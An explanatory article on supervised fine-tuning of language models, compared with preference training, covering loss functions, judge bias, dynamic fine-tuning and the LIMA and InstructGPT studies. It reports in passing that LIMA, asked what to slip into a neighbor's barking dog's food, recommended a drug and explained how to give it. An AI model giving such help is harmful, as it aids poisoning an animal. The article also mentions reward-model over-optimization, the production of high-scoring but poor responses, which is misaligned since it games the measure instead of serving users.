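# Supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations: what it achieves, how it compares with preference training, and how it fares in new domains

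## Demonstrations, preference pairs and binary labels

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers written by a human expert or a stronger language model. The model then becomes more likely to give similar answers. SFT is the simplest way to make a raw language model do what its users ask, and developers usually apply it first. They then tend to use methods that train on judgments instead of examples, where someone compares two responses to a prompt or marks a single response as good or bad. Researchers disagree about how much those judgments add, and about how well a model fine-tuned only on demonstrations handles unfamiliar prompts.

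### Probabilities over responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the response is complete. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole response $y$:

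$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before it. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it this way. Researchers also call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). All fine-tuning moves probability from some responses to others.

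Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, which produces a base model. If someone types "How do I get red wine out of a white cotton shirt?", the base model gives some probability to good advice, but also to bad advice, a joke, or five more questions about laundry, because any of these might follow the question on a web page. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the study behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues point out that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The base model may well have learned how to remove wine stains, but pretraining doesn't make the useful reply more probable than the typical one.

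### One prompt, three kinds of data

Here is the wine question in each of the three formats, in notation close to that of *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026).

| Format | Notation | What one training example contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | $(x, y^*)$ | The question, with a reply to imitate: "Blot the stain, don't rub it. Rinse with cold water, work in some detergent and wash. Keep the shirt out of the dryer until the stain has gone, because heat can set it." |
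| Preference pair | $(x, y_w, y_l)$ | The question, with two replies. Better: "Soak it in cold water, then wash it." Worse: "Wash it as hot as you can and tumble dry it." |
| Binary label | $(x, y, \text{good or bad})$ | The question, with one reply and a mark. "Wash it as hot as you can and tumble dry it": bad. |

A demonstration takes the most expert effort, because somebody has to know the answer and write it out well. For a preference pair, a model can write both replies and the expert only has to choose. Lambert (2025), in the introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of a human preference label at about 1 to 10 dollars and that of a label from an AI model at less than a cent. In the chapter on preference data, Lambert says the main intuition behind collecting judgments is that people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one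 than to produce a good one. An expert can also produce several pairs at once by ranking more than two replies. Ouyang and colleagues hired roughly 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations and also ranked between four and nine model outputs for each prompt. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, but these are strongly correlated, so they are worth less than 36 separate comparisons.

The "expert" is now often another model, which lowers all these prices. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) used GPT-4o to produce training data for school mathematics, at 0.23 cents per demonstration and 0.11 cents per preference label. Demonstrations still cost twice as much, but the difference is so small that it would hardly matter to anyone. Human data is still expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about half a million dollars for preference data as small.

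Binary labels are the easiest to collect. A user can produce one by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply, and no second reply is needed for comparison. But the user need not be an expert, so the label can be wrong. For example, someone might approve advice to use a hot wash before seeing how the clothes turn out.

Anyone with preference pairs can convert them into the other formats. Splitting a pair gives two binary labels, one good and one bad. Keeping only the better reply gives something that looks like a demonstration, but Lambert warns that the chosen reply is often merely better than the alternative shown. If one reply recommends hot water and the other recommends hot water followed by an iron, the pair correctly marks the first as better, but using that reply as a demonstration teaches the model to give the bad advice of using hot water.

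Even excellent demonstrations are limited because each contains only one reply. The wine question has dozens of good replies, and a demonstration gives no information about which of the others come close. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey from a statistical perspective that shares its title with Lambert's book, lists safety, politeness, tone and creativity among the properties that are hard to capture in a single correct response.

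### The order of training, and two meanings of "baseline"

Developers usually run SFT after pretraining and follow it with preference training. *Value Drifts* (2025) describes this order as common practice, which developers follow because it makes training more stable and the final model better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one form of preference training, developers first fit a reward model to the preference pairs so that it can score any response, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the pairs without a separate reward model, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses binary labels. Developers of reasoning models also run reinforcement learning on problems in areas such as mathematics, and Raghavendra and colleagues point out that some have improved a base model this way without SFT.

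Because of this order, the word "baseline" has two meanings in the literature that are easy to confuse. It can mean the model that others are compared against or the model that further training starts from. Ouyang and colleagues use it both ways. They report how often people prefer each other model's output to that of their largest SFT model, which has 175 billion parameters and which they chose because its quality was near the middle of the group. They also start their reinforcement learning from SFT models.

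When a paper reports that preference training beats SFT, the better model has usually had both. The result shows that the second stage helped, but not whether spending the same money on more demonstrations would have worked as well. Testing that requires an experiment with a fixed budget, like the one Raghavendra and colleagues ran.

### Whose text the model learns from, and how far it may move

Training data is on-policy when the responses come from the model being trained, and off-policy when they come from any other source. Strictly, on-policy means that each update uses responses from the latest version of the model. Lambert notes that people who collect preference data use the term more loosely, to include responses from the current family of models. Demonstrations are nearly always off-policy. According to Lambert, developers don't worry about this at the SFT stage because they apply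 SFT directly to a base model, which hardly has a policy for the data to match, and because the SFT loss (the quantity that training reduces) doesn't contrast a good response with a bad one.

In preference training, developers worry about how far the model moves from its starting point. A reward model imitates human judgment imperfectly, so training hard enough to raise the score will produce high-scoring but badly written responses. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of the starting model, generally the SFT model, as a reference model and penalize the trained model for moving away from it. Ouyang and colleagues added such a penalty at every token to limit this over-optimization.

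The measure of how far the model has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence measures how much more probable responses sampled from the trained model have become, on average and on a logarithmic scale. It is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose the wine question has only two possible replies, the cold soak and the hot wash, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. Training that raises the cold soak to 90% produces a KL divergence of about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If the reference model gives the cold soak only 1%, getting to 90% produces a divergence of about 3.8, ten times as much. A KL penalty is therefore small when training favors a reply the reference model already gives fairly often, and large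 when training introduces one it almost never gives. This is a large part of why SFT matters to the preference training that follows. Good demonstrations make the right kind of reply common enough for preference training to pick it out.

### Win rates and the judges behind them

Much of the evidence on these methods consists of win rates, where a win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a reference response. (The term "reference response" is unrelated to the reference model.) Studies use different reference responses. Ouyang and colleagues use the output of their largest SFT model, while Karouzos and colleagues use a summary or answer from the dataset. The same win rate in two papers can therefore describe models of very different quality.

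Language models have largely replaced people as judges. Human judges often disagree with one another; the contractors who labeled the InstructGPT training data agreed about 73% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5-nano, against three human annotators on 60 question-answering items in each domain. It agreed with the humans in 62–80% of cases, compared with 69–77% agreement among the humans themselves.

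Random disagreement of this size does limited harm to an average. It pulls win rates toward 50%, so a model with a true win rate of 70% would get about 60% from a judge that is right three times in four. Systematic bias is worse, because adding more prompts doesn't remove it. The best-known examples are position bias, where the order of the two responses affects the verdict, verbosity bias, where their length affects it, and self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs over those of other models.

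The size of these biases depends heavily on the judge and how recent it is. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (October 2026) gave seven language-model judges pairs of answers, one known to be better than the other. They then inserted a cue that should make no difference and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they resent the same prompt. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for the two judges from 2024, and at most 6 for the five from 2026. All five newer judges penalize padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. Reactions to an emotional tone or an invented citation have not weakened. Averaged over the tests on factual questions, such cues lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 94% to 77%. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that some of that may be sound judgment, since a fake citation deserves suspicion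 and an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear.

Judges of the same generation differ too. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the judge models favored longer responses, and only Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward shorter ones. These biases can affect comparisons of training methods, because the methods change the style of a model's answers as well as their content. If preference training makes answers longer, a judge biased toward long responses will rate the training as more effective than a judge biased toward short ones. Karouzos and colleagues randomized the order of the responses, which addresses position bias but not other biases, such as length bias.

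### Three changes that share one name

Researchers use "shift" for almost any difference between a model's training conditions and the conditions in which people use it, and the term covers at least three separate things.

The prompts can change while the standard for a good answer stays the same. For example, a model trained on laundry questions may be asked about bicycle chains, and a good answer is still accurate and practical. The kind of prompt used in training is the source domain, and the new kind is the target domain. Karouzos and colleagues trained models on questions from the Reddit forum AskEngineers and tested them on questions from AskCulinary. They also report the generalization gap, which is the score in the source domain minus the score in the target domain.

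The standard for a good answer can change even if the prompt stays the same. At a museum's help desk, the right reply to the wine question might be to leave the shirt alone and call a conservator. Karouzos and colleagues include such implicit preference criteria in their definition of domain shift, along with style and topic. The text and the standard often change together. In the paper's summarization test, the models move from informal Reddit posts to newspaper articles, which differ both in the text and in what makes a good summary, so either difference could cause a lower score.

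The third change is in the text that the model continues, and it can happen even on a prompt from the training set. During SFT, the model predicts each token of a reply from the expert's preceding tokens, but in use it predicts each token from the ones it has already produced. If its reply to the wine question opens with "First, iron the shirt", it has to continue from a sentence that no expert would have written, and no demonstration shows what to do next. This mismatch is called exposure bias.

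Saying that SFT generalizes poorly doesn't identify which of the three problems a model has, and each would need a different remedy. More varied demonstrations could help with new prompts. Demonstrations written to the old standard will keep teaching that standard, however many are added. A model that goes wrong when continuing its own text may need practice on text it has generated.

That leaves three questions. How good is a model trained only on demonstrations, when the prompts are like the ones they covered? What do preference pairs and binary labels add? How much of what the model learned still holds when the prompts, the standard or the preceding text differ from those in the demonstrations?

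## What the SFT objective rewards

For a prompt $x$ with demonstrated response $y^*$, the SFT loss is the negative log-likelihood of that response, summed over its tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y^* \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t}, x)$$

A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 1, and the amount it adds grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. Training lowers the average loss, also called the cross-entropy loss, over all the demonstrations.

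The SFT loss gives every token equal weight, however much it matters to the answer. Each token adds the negative natural log of the probability the model gave it. Suppose the expert's advice for cleaning a shirt is "Rinse with cold water, work in some detergent", and the model gives "cold" a probability of 50% and "work" a probability of 5%. Then "cold" adds 0.69 to the loss and "work" adds 3.00, even though hot water could ruin the shirt and "add some detergent" would have been equally good advice.

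### Matching everything that experts write

Suppose the experts' replies to a prompt follow a distribution $p$. The average loss then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how varied the experts' replies are, and training can't change it. Lowering the loss therefore means lowering the KL divergence from the experts' distribution to the model's. The KL penalty in preference training averages over the model's replies, but this divergence averages over the experts', so a reply that experts sometimes write and the model almost never gives adds a lot to the loss.

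SFT spreads probability over everything the experts write, including their mistakes. Suppose 70% of experts recommend a cold soak for the wine stain, 20% recommend salt, and 10% mistakenly recommend a hot wash. The loss is lowest, at 0.80, when the model copies those proportions exactly. A model that recommended the cold soak 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time would give better advice, but its loss would be 1.40.

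Most datasets, however, have only one demonstration per prompt. For such a prompt taken alone, the loss is lowest when the model gives all the probability to that one reply. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that nothing in the loss stops the model before it reaches this point. Training usually ends well before then, and similar prompts with different replies counteract this, but the model's answers still tend to become less varied.

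### Four replies to one question

Suppose the wine question has only four possible replies, and the model computes a separate score (a logit) for each. It turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The expert wrote the blotting reply, which has a probability of 0.05, so the loss is $-\log 0.05 = 3.00$.

With a step size of 1, one step of gradient descent on the loss raises the score of the demonstrated reply by one minus its probability, and lowers the score of every other reply by that reply's own probability. Here is one such step.

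| Reply | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after (rounded) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Take it to a dry cleaner." | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.39 |
| "Soak it in bleach mixed with ammonia." | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.28 |
| "Soak it in cold water, then wash it." | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.16 |
| "Blot the stain, don't rub it…" (the expert's) | 0.05 | +0.95 | 0.16 |

Bleach and ammonia give off toxic gas together, whereas the dry cleaner is merely a dull suggestion. The step lowers the dry cleaner's score more, only because that reply was more probable. If the two replies swapped probabilities, the loss would still be 3.00 and the changes in score would swap too. The cold soak also loses score, although it is good advice. (Its probability rises slightly because the scores above it fall further.)

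A real network builds replies from tokens using shared parameters rather than storing a separate score for each reply, so training on the blotting reply will also raise the scores of similar replies, probably including the cold soak. That helps, but the model learned the resemblance in pretraining, not from the loss. In a single-token example from Li, Chen and colleagues, training on "I like coffee" lowers the score of "tea". A preference pair or a binary label could identify the bleach reply as bad, which a demonstration of blotting can't do.

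### A reward for exact copies

Reinforcement learning updates the model along the policy gradient, which weights each sampled response $y$ by its reward $r(x, y)$:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the SFT update in the same form. SFT follows $\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x)$. This equals a sum over all possible responses in which an indicator, $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$, removes every response except the expert's. Multiplying and dividing each term by the model's probability turns the sum into an average over the model's own samples:

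$$\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

SFT is therefore equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for an exact copy of the demonstration and 0 for anything else, weighted by one over the response's probability. In the wine example, the cold soak and the bleach both get a reward of 0, and the weight on the demonstration is 1/0.05, or 20.

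Wu and colleagues blame the weight for much of SFT's weakness on unfamiliar problems. The weight approaches infinity as the probability of the expert's response approaches zero, and they argue that this produces disproportionately large gradients and makes the model overfit rare examples. The algebra is right, but the claim about large gradients needs qualifying because SFT doesn't sample responses from the model. The weight of 20 exactly cancels the model's 1-in-20 chance of producing the blotting reply. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of the update to a correct token's score is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so it never exceeds 1. SFT does still push hardest on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability.

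### Dynamic fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues' correction, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the probability $p_t$ that the model currently gives that token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t) \log p_t$$

The stop-gradient operator, $\mathrm{sg}$, makes the training program treat the multiplier as a constant. The multiplier cancels the $1/p$ weight, so DFT in effect raises the token's probability $p$ instead of its logarithm. The update to the score shrinks from $1 - p$ to $p(1 - p)$. For a token at 50%, the update falls from 0.50 to 0.25, but for a token at 5%, it falls from 0.95 to about 0.05. DFT therefore learns mostly from tokens that were already plausible.

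The one-line change had a large effect on mathematics scores. Wu and colleagues trained five models of up to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 problems with worked solutions and tested them on five benchmarks. Every model had a higher average score with DFT than with SFT. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 6.7% to 2.5%, while DFT raised it to 8.6%.

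The policy-gradient argument probably isn't the main explanation for why DFT works. The argument applies to whole responses, but when Wu and colleagues weighted whole responses by their probability, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.8%, about the same as before training. A long response has such a low probability that multiplying the loss by it leaves almost nothing to learn from. Weighting each token separately gave 31.6%. Li, Qiu and colleagues instead kept the ordinary loss but skipped every token with a probability below 20%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored 38.2%, compared with 22.7% for SFT and 36.5% for an objective equivalent to DFT. A simpler explanation is that a model already good at mathematics gains little from copying the surprising tokens in someone else's solution. Wu and colleagues report that the tokens DFT leaves improbable are mostly punctuation and words like "the" and "let".

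The test conditions may also have favored DFT. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, so tokens were drawn according to the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favor the most likely tokens. DFT concentrates probability on tokens that were already likely, and that alone can raise scores at a temperature of 1.

An objective that concentrates on the model's existing guesses does harm if those guesses are poor. Li, Qiu and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, models gave the tokens in the training data an average probability of around 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 for medicine and 0.01 for puzzles about letters drawn with keyboard characters. The DFT-like objective clearly beat SFT in mathematics, roughly matched it in medicine and failed completely on the puzzles. In general instruction following, the objective did better relative to SFT as model size increased. Wu and colleagues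 saw the same weakness on factual questions, where DFT left the model slightly worse than before training.

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that DFT also lowered scores on medical questions when they trained on 10,000 examples. They suggest that giving more weight to high-probability examples makes those examples more probable still, which raises their weight again, so the model learns from a shrinking part of the data.

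| Test and model | Before training | SFT | DFT or equivalent | Study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 | Wu and colleagues |
| Mathematics, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 | Wu and colleagues |
| Python programming, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62.2 | 54.9 | 67.7 | Wu and colleagues |
| Medical questions, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 | Li, Qiu and colleagues |
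| Medical questions, LLaMA-2-7B | 31.4 | 33.4 | 29.2 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Factual questions from web users | 31.2 | 36.6 | 30.1 | Wu and colleagues |
| Letter puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | Li, Qiu and colleagues |

To fix this, Zhu and colleagues add a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. This raised the medical score from 29.2% to 42.0%. Adding the same penalty to ordinary SFT gave only 31.0%, so the benefit came from the combination. More data also helped. With 100,000 medical examples, DFT without the penalty reached 38.1% and overtook SFT. Researchers have since proposed many other weightings. *PriFT* (2026) lists several, including one that weights tokens by how spread out the model's predictions are. *Success Can Still Fail* (2026), a study of models trained repeatedly on their own output, compares SFT and DFT, each with and without the penalty.

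Better demonstrations can achieve much of what a better loss does. When Wu and colleagues replaced their training set with reasoning written by the model DeepSeek-R1 and trained for three passes instead of one, SFT's average for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 18.0% to 29.2%. That is close to DFT's average on the original data, though the same changes raised DFT's average to 38.2%. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of the failures researchers attribute to the loss come from narrow training data.

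### A loose lower bound on reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect the two methods in a different way. Suppose someone collects responses from a source $\mu$, which could be a person or a model, and keeps only the successful ones. Give each success a reward of 1 and each failure a reward of 0. The model's expected reward $J$ then satisfies

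$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, r(x, y)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[r(x, y) \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] + \text{constant}$$

The equality reweights the source's responses so that they can be used in place of the model's. The inequality applies $u \geq 1 + \log u$, which holds for any positive $u$, to the ratio of the two probabilities. The reward on the right removes the failures, leaving the log-likelihood of the successful responses, which is what SFT maximizes. SFT on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward, which helps explain why such a simple method often works well.

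The bound is exact only when the model still matches the source, so that the ratio is 1, and it loosens as the model moves away. Suppose the cold soak and the blotting reply are equally good and the source gives each half the time. A model that gives the cold soak 99% of the time has an expected reward of 1, because both replies succeed, but the bound is −0.61. Reinforcement learning could not improve this model's reward, but SFT would push it back toward an even split.

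Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by weighting each demonstration according to how much more probable it is under a recent copy of the model than under the source. They limit the weights so that a few examples can't dominate. Their method scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME and beat ordinary SFT on the same data. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, which trained the method for only one pass, DFT had the higher average on four of the five models, and Qin and Springenberg's method had the higher average on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 39.6% to 37.2%.

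### Can an imitator surpass its experts?

If SFT rewards only copying, it seems that a model trained on demonstrations could never be better than the people who wrote them. The argument has four premises:

1. With enough data, a sufficiently flexible model that minimizes the SFT loss reproduces the experts' distribution.
2. Every expert is equally likely to have answered any given prompt.
3. People use the model by sampling from the distribution it learned.
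4. The model's quality is the average score of its responses.

The model's responses are therefore a random mixture of the experts' responses, and its score is the average of theirs. If three experts score 60, 70 and 80, the model scores 70. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that the model can't beat its best expert under these assumptions.

This conclusion assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer any given question, which is rarely true. If a chemist answers the questions about stains and a tailor answers those about tears, a model that copies both will outscore either of them on a mixed test. Zhang and colleagues accept that the conclusion may not hold without this assumption.

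People can also sample from the model's distribution at a lower temperature, which acts as a majority vote that removes individual errors. Suppose every expert gives the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of four wrong answers at random. A model that copies them faithfully is right 60% of the time, but the right answer is by far the most common, so always choosing the most probable answer gives 100% accuracy.

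Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small models on human chess games from Lichess, limiting each model's data to players below a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, which fits the idea that weaker players play reasonably well between occasional blunders, and that they blunder in different ways. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its data.

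A low sampling temperature acts like a majority vote, so it can't correct an error that most experts share. If 60% of them wrongly recommend hot water, it raises the share of bad advice from 60% to 100%. Voting also works less well on prose than on chess moves, because temperature acts on one token at a time. If 60% of experts give good advice but split evenly between starting with "Blot", "Rinse" and "Soak", while the other 40% all start with "Bleach", then "Bleach" is the most probable first word.

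Filtering the demonstrations changes the distribution that the model copies. Qin and Springenberg use an example with two levers, where the right one always wins and the left one wins half the time. Someone who pulls each equally often wins 75% of the time. Two thirds of those winning pulls are on the right lever, so a model that copies only the winning pulls wins 83% of the time. Filtering the model's own pulls in the same way and training again raises this to 90%.

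Wu and colleagues did something similar with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They sampled four answers from the model to each of 100,000 questions and fine-tuned it on the roughly 140,000 answers that a checking program marked correct. The model's average score rose from 15.9% to 24.0%, compared with 18.0% after SFT on the dataset's own solutions.

Each round of filtering can improve the model only so much, because a filter can't select a success that the source never produces. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) adds that discarding failures encourages the model to stay close to the source, which limits its progress until someone collects new samples. *CUA-Master* (2026) trains a system for operating computers by repeatedly collecting verified successes and fine-tuning on the growing set. It then switches to reinforcement learning to get past what it calls a "capability plateau".

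Filtering also requires someone or something to decide which responses succeeded. That decision is a binary label, even if training uses only the good examples. The mathematics result therefore shows only that imitation can beat the expert when combined with such labels.

The same applies to sampling several answers and choosing the best. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, but someone still has to recognize the right answer. The attempts also have to differ, and SFT tends to make them more alike.

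Li, Chen and colleagues measured this effect by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary SFT and with their own method, GEM, which takes probability mainly from the most likely wrong tokens and largely leaves the unlikely ones alone. Both models solved about 33% of a set of Python problems with a single attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, the SFT model solved 75.5% at least once and the GEM model 82.5%. When a reward model chose the best of 32 replies to general questions, GEM's win rate was 3.1 points higher. Running tests on a hundred programs is easy and fairly reliable, but choosing among a hundred replies about a wine stain takes a person or a reward model, and either can choose badly.

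## What demonstrations achieve on their own

The best-known measurement of what demonstrations add to a base model is still the InstructGPT study. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, a base model with up to 175 billion parameters, on replies written by contractors screened for skill at recognizing and handling sensitive content. The training set had about 13,000 prompts, nearly nine in ten written by contractors and the rest submitted by OpenAI's customers. The prompts were less varied than their number suggests, because the team built several training examples from a single instruction by changing the worked examples shown with it. Half the replies to contractor-written prompts were no longer than 18 tokens, about one sentence.

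Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes over the data. The loss on held-out demonstrations got worse after the first pass, but people's ratings of the model's answers continued to improve. This may be because the loss measures how closely the model matches one expert's wording, while raters only care whether the answer is good. They therefore chose the final SFT model by its score from a reward model trained on human comparisons, so their demonstrations-only baseline had already benefited from some of those comparisons.

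Contractors then compared the models on prompts from customers whose data was not in the training set. Plain GPT-3 did worst, followed by GPT-3 with a prompt containing worked examples, then the SFT model, then the RLHF model. The worked-example prompt came from a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts. Contractors preferred the RLHF model to the SFT model 73% of the time and to prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, so against the RLHF model, prompted GPT-3 did about as well as the model trained on 13,000 demonstrations.

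The kind of demonstration mattered more than the number. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions. The FLAN model beat the SFT model only 30% of the time, and the T0 model beat it 27% of the time. Public collections favor tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

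SFT also took little computation, about 0.1% of what pretraining had taken. When the team gave the models the openings of toxic texts to continue, the SFT model's continuations were the least toxic, but also the least plausible and the least popular. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model was producing very short or degenerate text. Short text would fit the 18-token demonstrations, since SFT also copies the length of the experts' replies.

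### A thousand examples

If two hours of prompt-writing can rival 13,000 demonstrations, the base model must already have been able to do much of what the demonstrations showed. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *LIMA* as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

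Zhou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 demonstrations. They collected 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing task collection. The prompts varied widely, but the answers were all written in the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answers equal or better 65% of the time against OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. These figures include ties, so the workers strictly preferred GPT-4 in 57% of cases.

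Those systems had different base models, so it is hard to attribute the results to the demonstrations. The cleanest comparison is with a version of Alpaca that Zhou and colleagues trained from the same base model on 52,000 model-written demonstrations. The crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA.

In smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, Zhou and colleagues increased the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold and saw no improvement. Filtering the examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Some of that gain could be due to length alone, because the grader, GPT-3.5 Turbo, tends to give padded answers higher grades, and the filter had removed every answer shorter than 1,200 characters.

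LIMA was trained on 1,000 single exchanges, and it lost track of the conversation within three turns in six of ten tests. Adding 30 example conversations to its training data raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. This is the most striking result in favor of the hypothesis, because it's hard to believe that 30 examples taught the model to hold a conversation from scratch.

LIMA was weaker at refusing harmful requests. Its training set had 13 examples of such refusals. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it tended to fail when the intent was implicit. For example, when asked what to slip into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, it recommended a drug and explained how to give it.

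### Tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis

Even if a thousand examples are enough to make a popular assistant, a million might teach it more. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) raises this objection to the few-example and prompting results, which show that superficial methods work to a certain degree but don't measure how much of alignment is superficial.

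Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) call the superficial alignment hypothesis incomplete because performance on many tasks levels off only after a lot of fine-tuning, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026).

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the benefit of more demonstrations depends on what one measures. It fine-tuned the base model Qwen3-4B on 3,468 crowd-written demonstrations from the OpenAssistant project, and separately on the far larger Tülu 3 collection. The model trained on Tülu 3 obeyed explicit constraints, such as a required format, on 71.7% of prompts, compared with 57.5% for the one trained on OpenAssistant. It did no better at school mathematics (80.7% compared with 83.6%) or at writing accurate short biographies (34.4%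 of claims supported by evidence, compared with 36.0%). The datasets differ in more than size, so this isn't a clean test. Still, the largest gain from more data was in obeying instructions about format, which is some evidence against the hypothesis that a few examples are enough to teach format.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues think the dispute persists because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. They measure how complex a task $T$ is by asking how short a program $P$ can be and still score at least $\delta$ on it:

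$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \geq \delta\}$$

$C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the same quantity when the program can also use a pretrained model with weights $\theta$. Under the hypothesis, for many tasks of practical interest, the quantity is large without the model and small with it. The program might contain a few compressed training examples, a small change to the weights, or a prompt, so three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis can be measured on a single scale, in bits. No one can compute the shortest program, but the length of any program that works is an upper bound.

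In tests on mathematics, translation and instruction following, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some of the tasks. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been through pretraining typically took a program of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training (all the fine-tuning that follows pretraining), much shorter programs reached the same level. So post-training makes strong performance much easier to reach, even if the base model could in principle already do the tasks.

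I would hesitate to call 151 kilobytes superficial, though, since that much plain English is about 25,000 words, enough to explain quite a lot besides style. The new definition also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. The hypothesis is now only that many easily adapted tasks exist, so finding others that need heavy training doesn't count against it.

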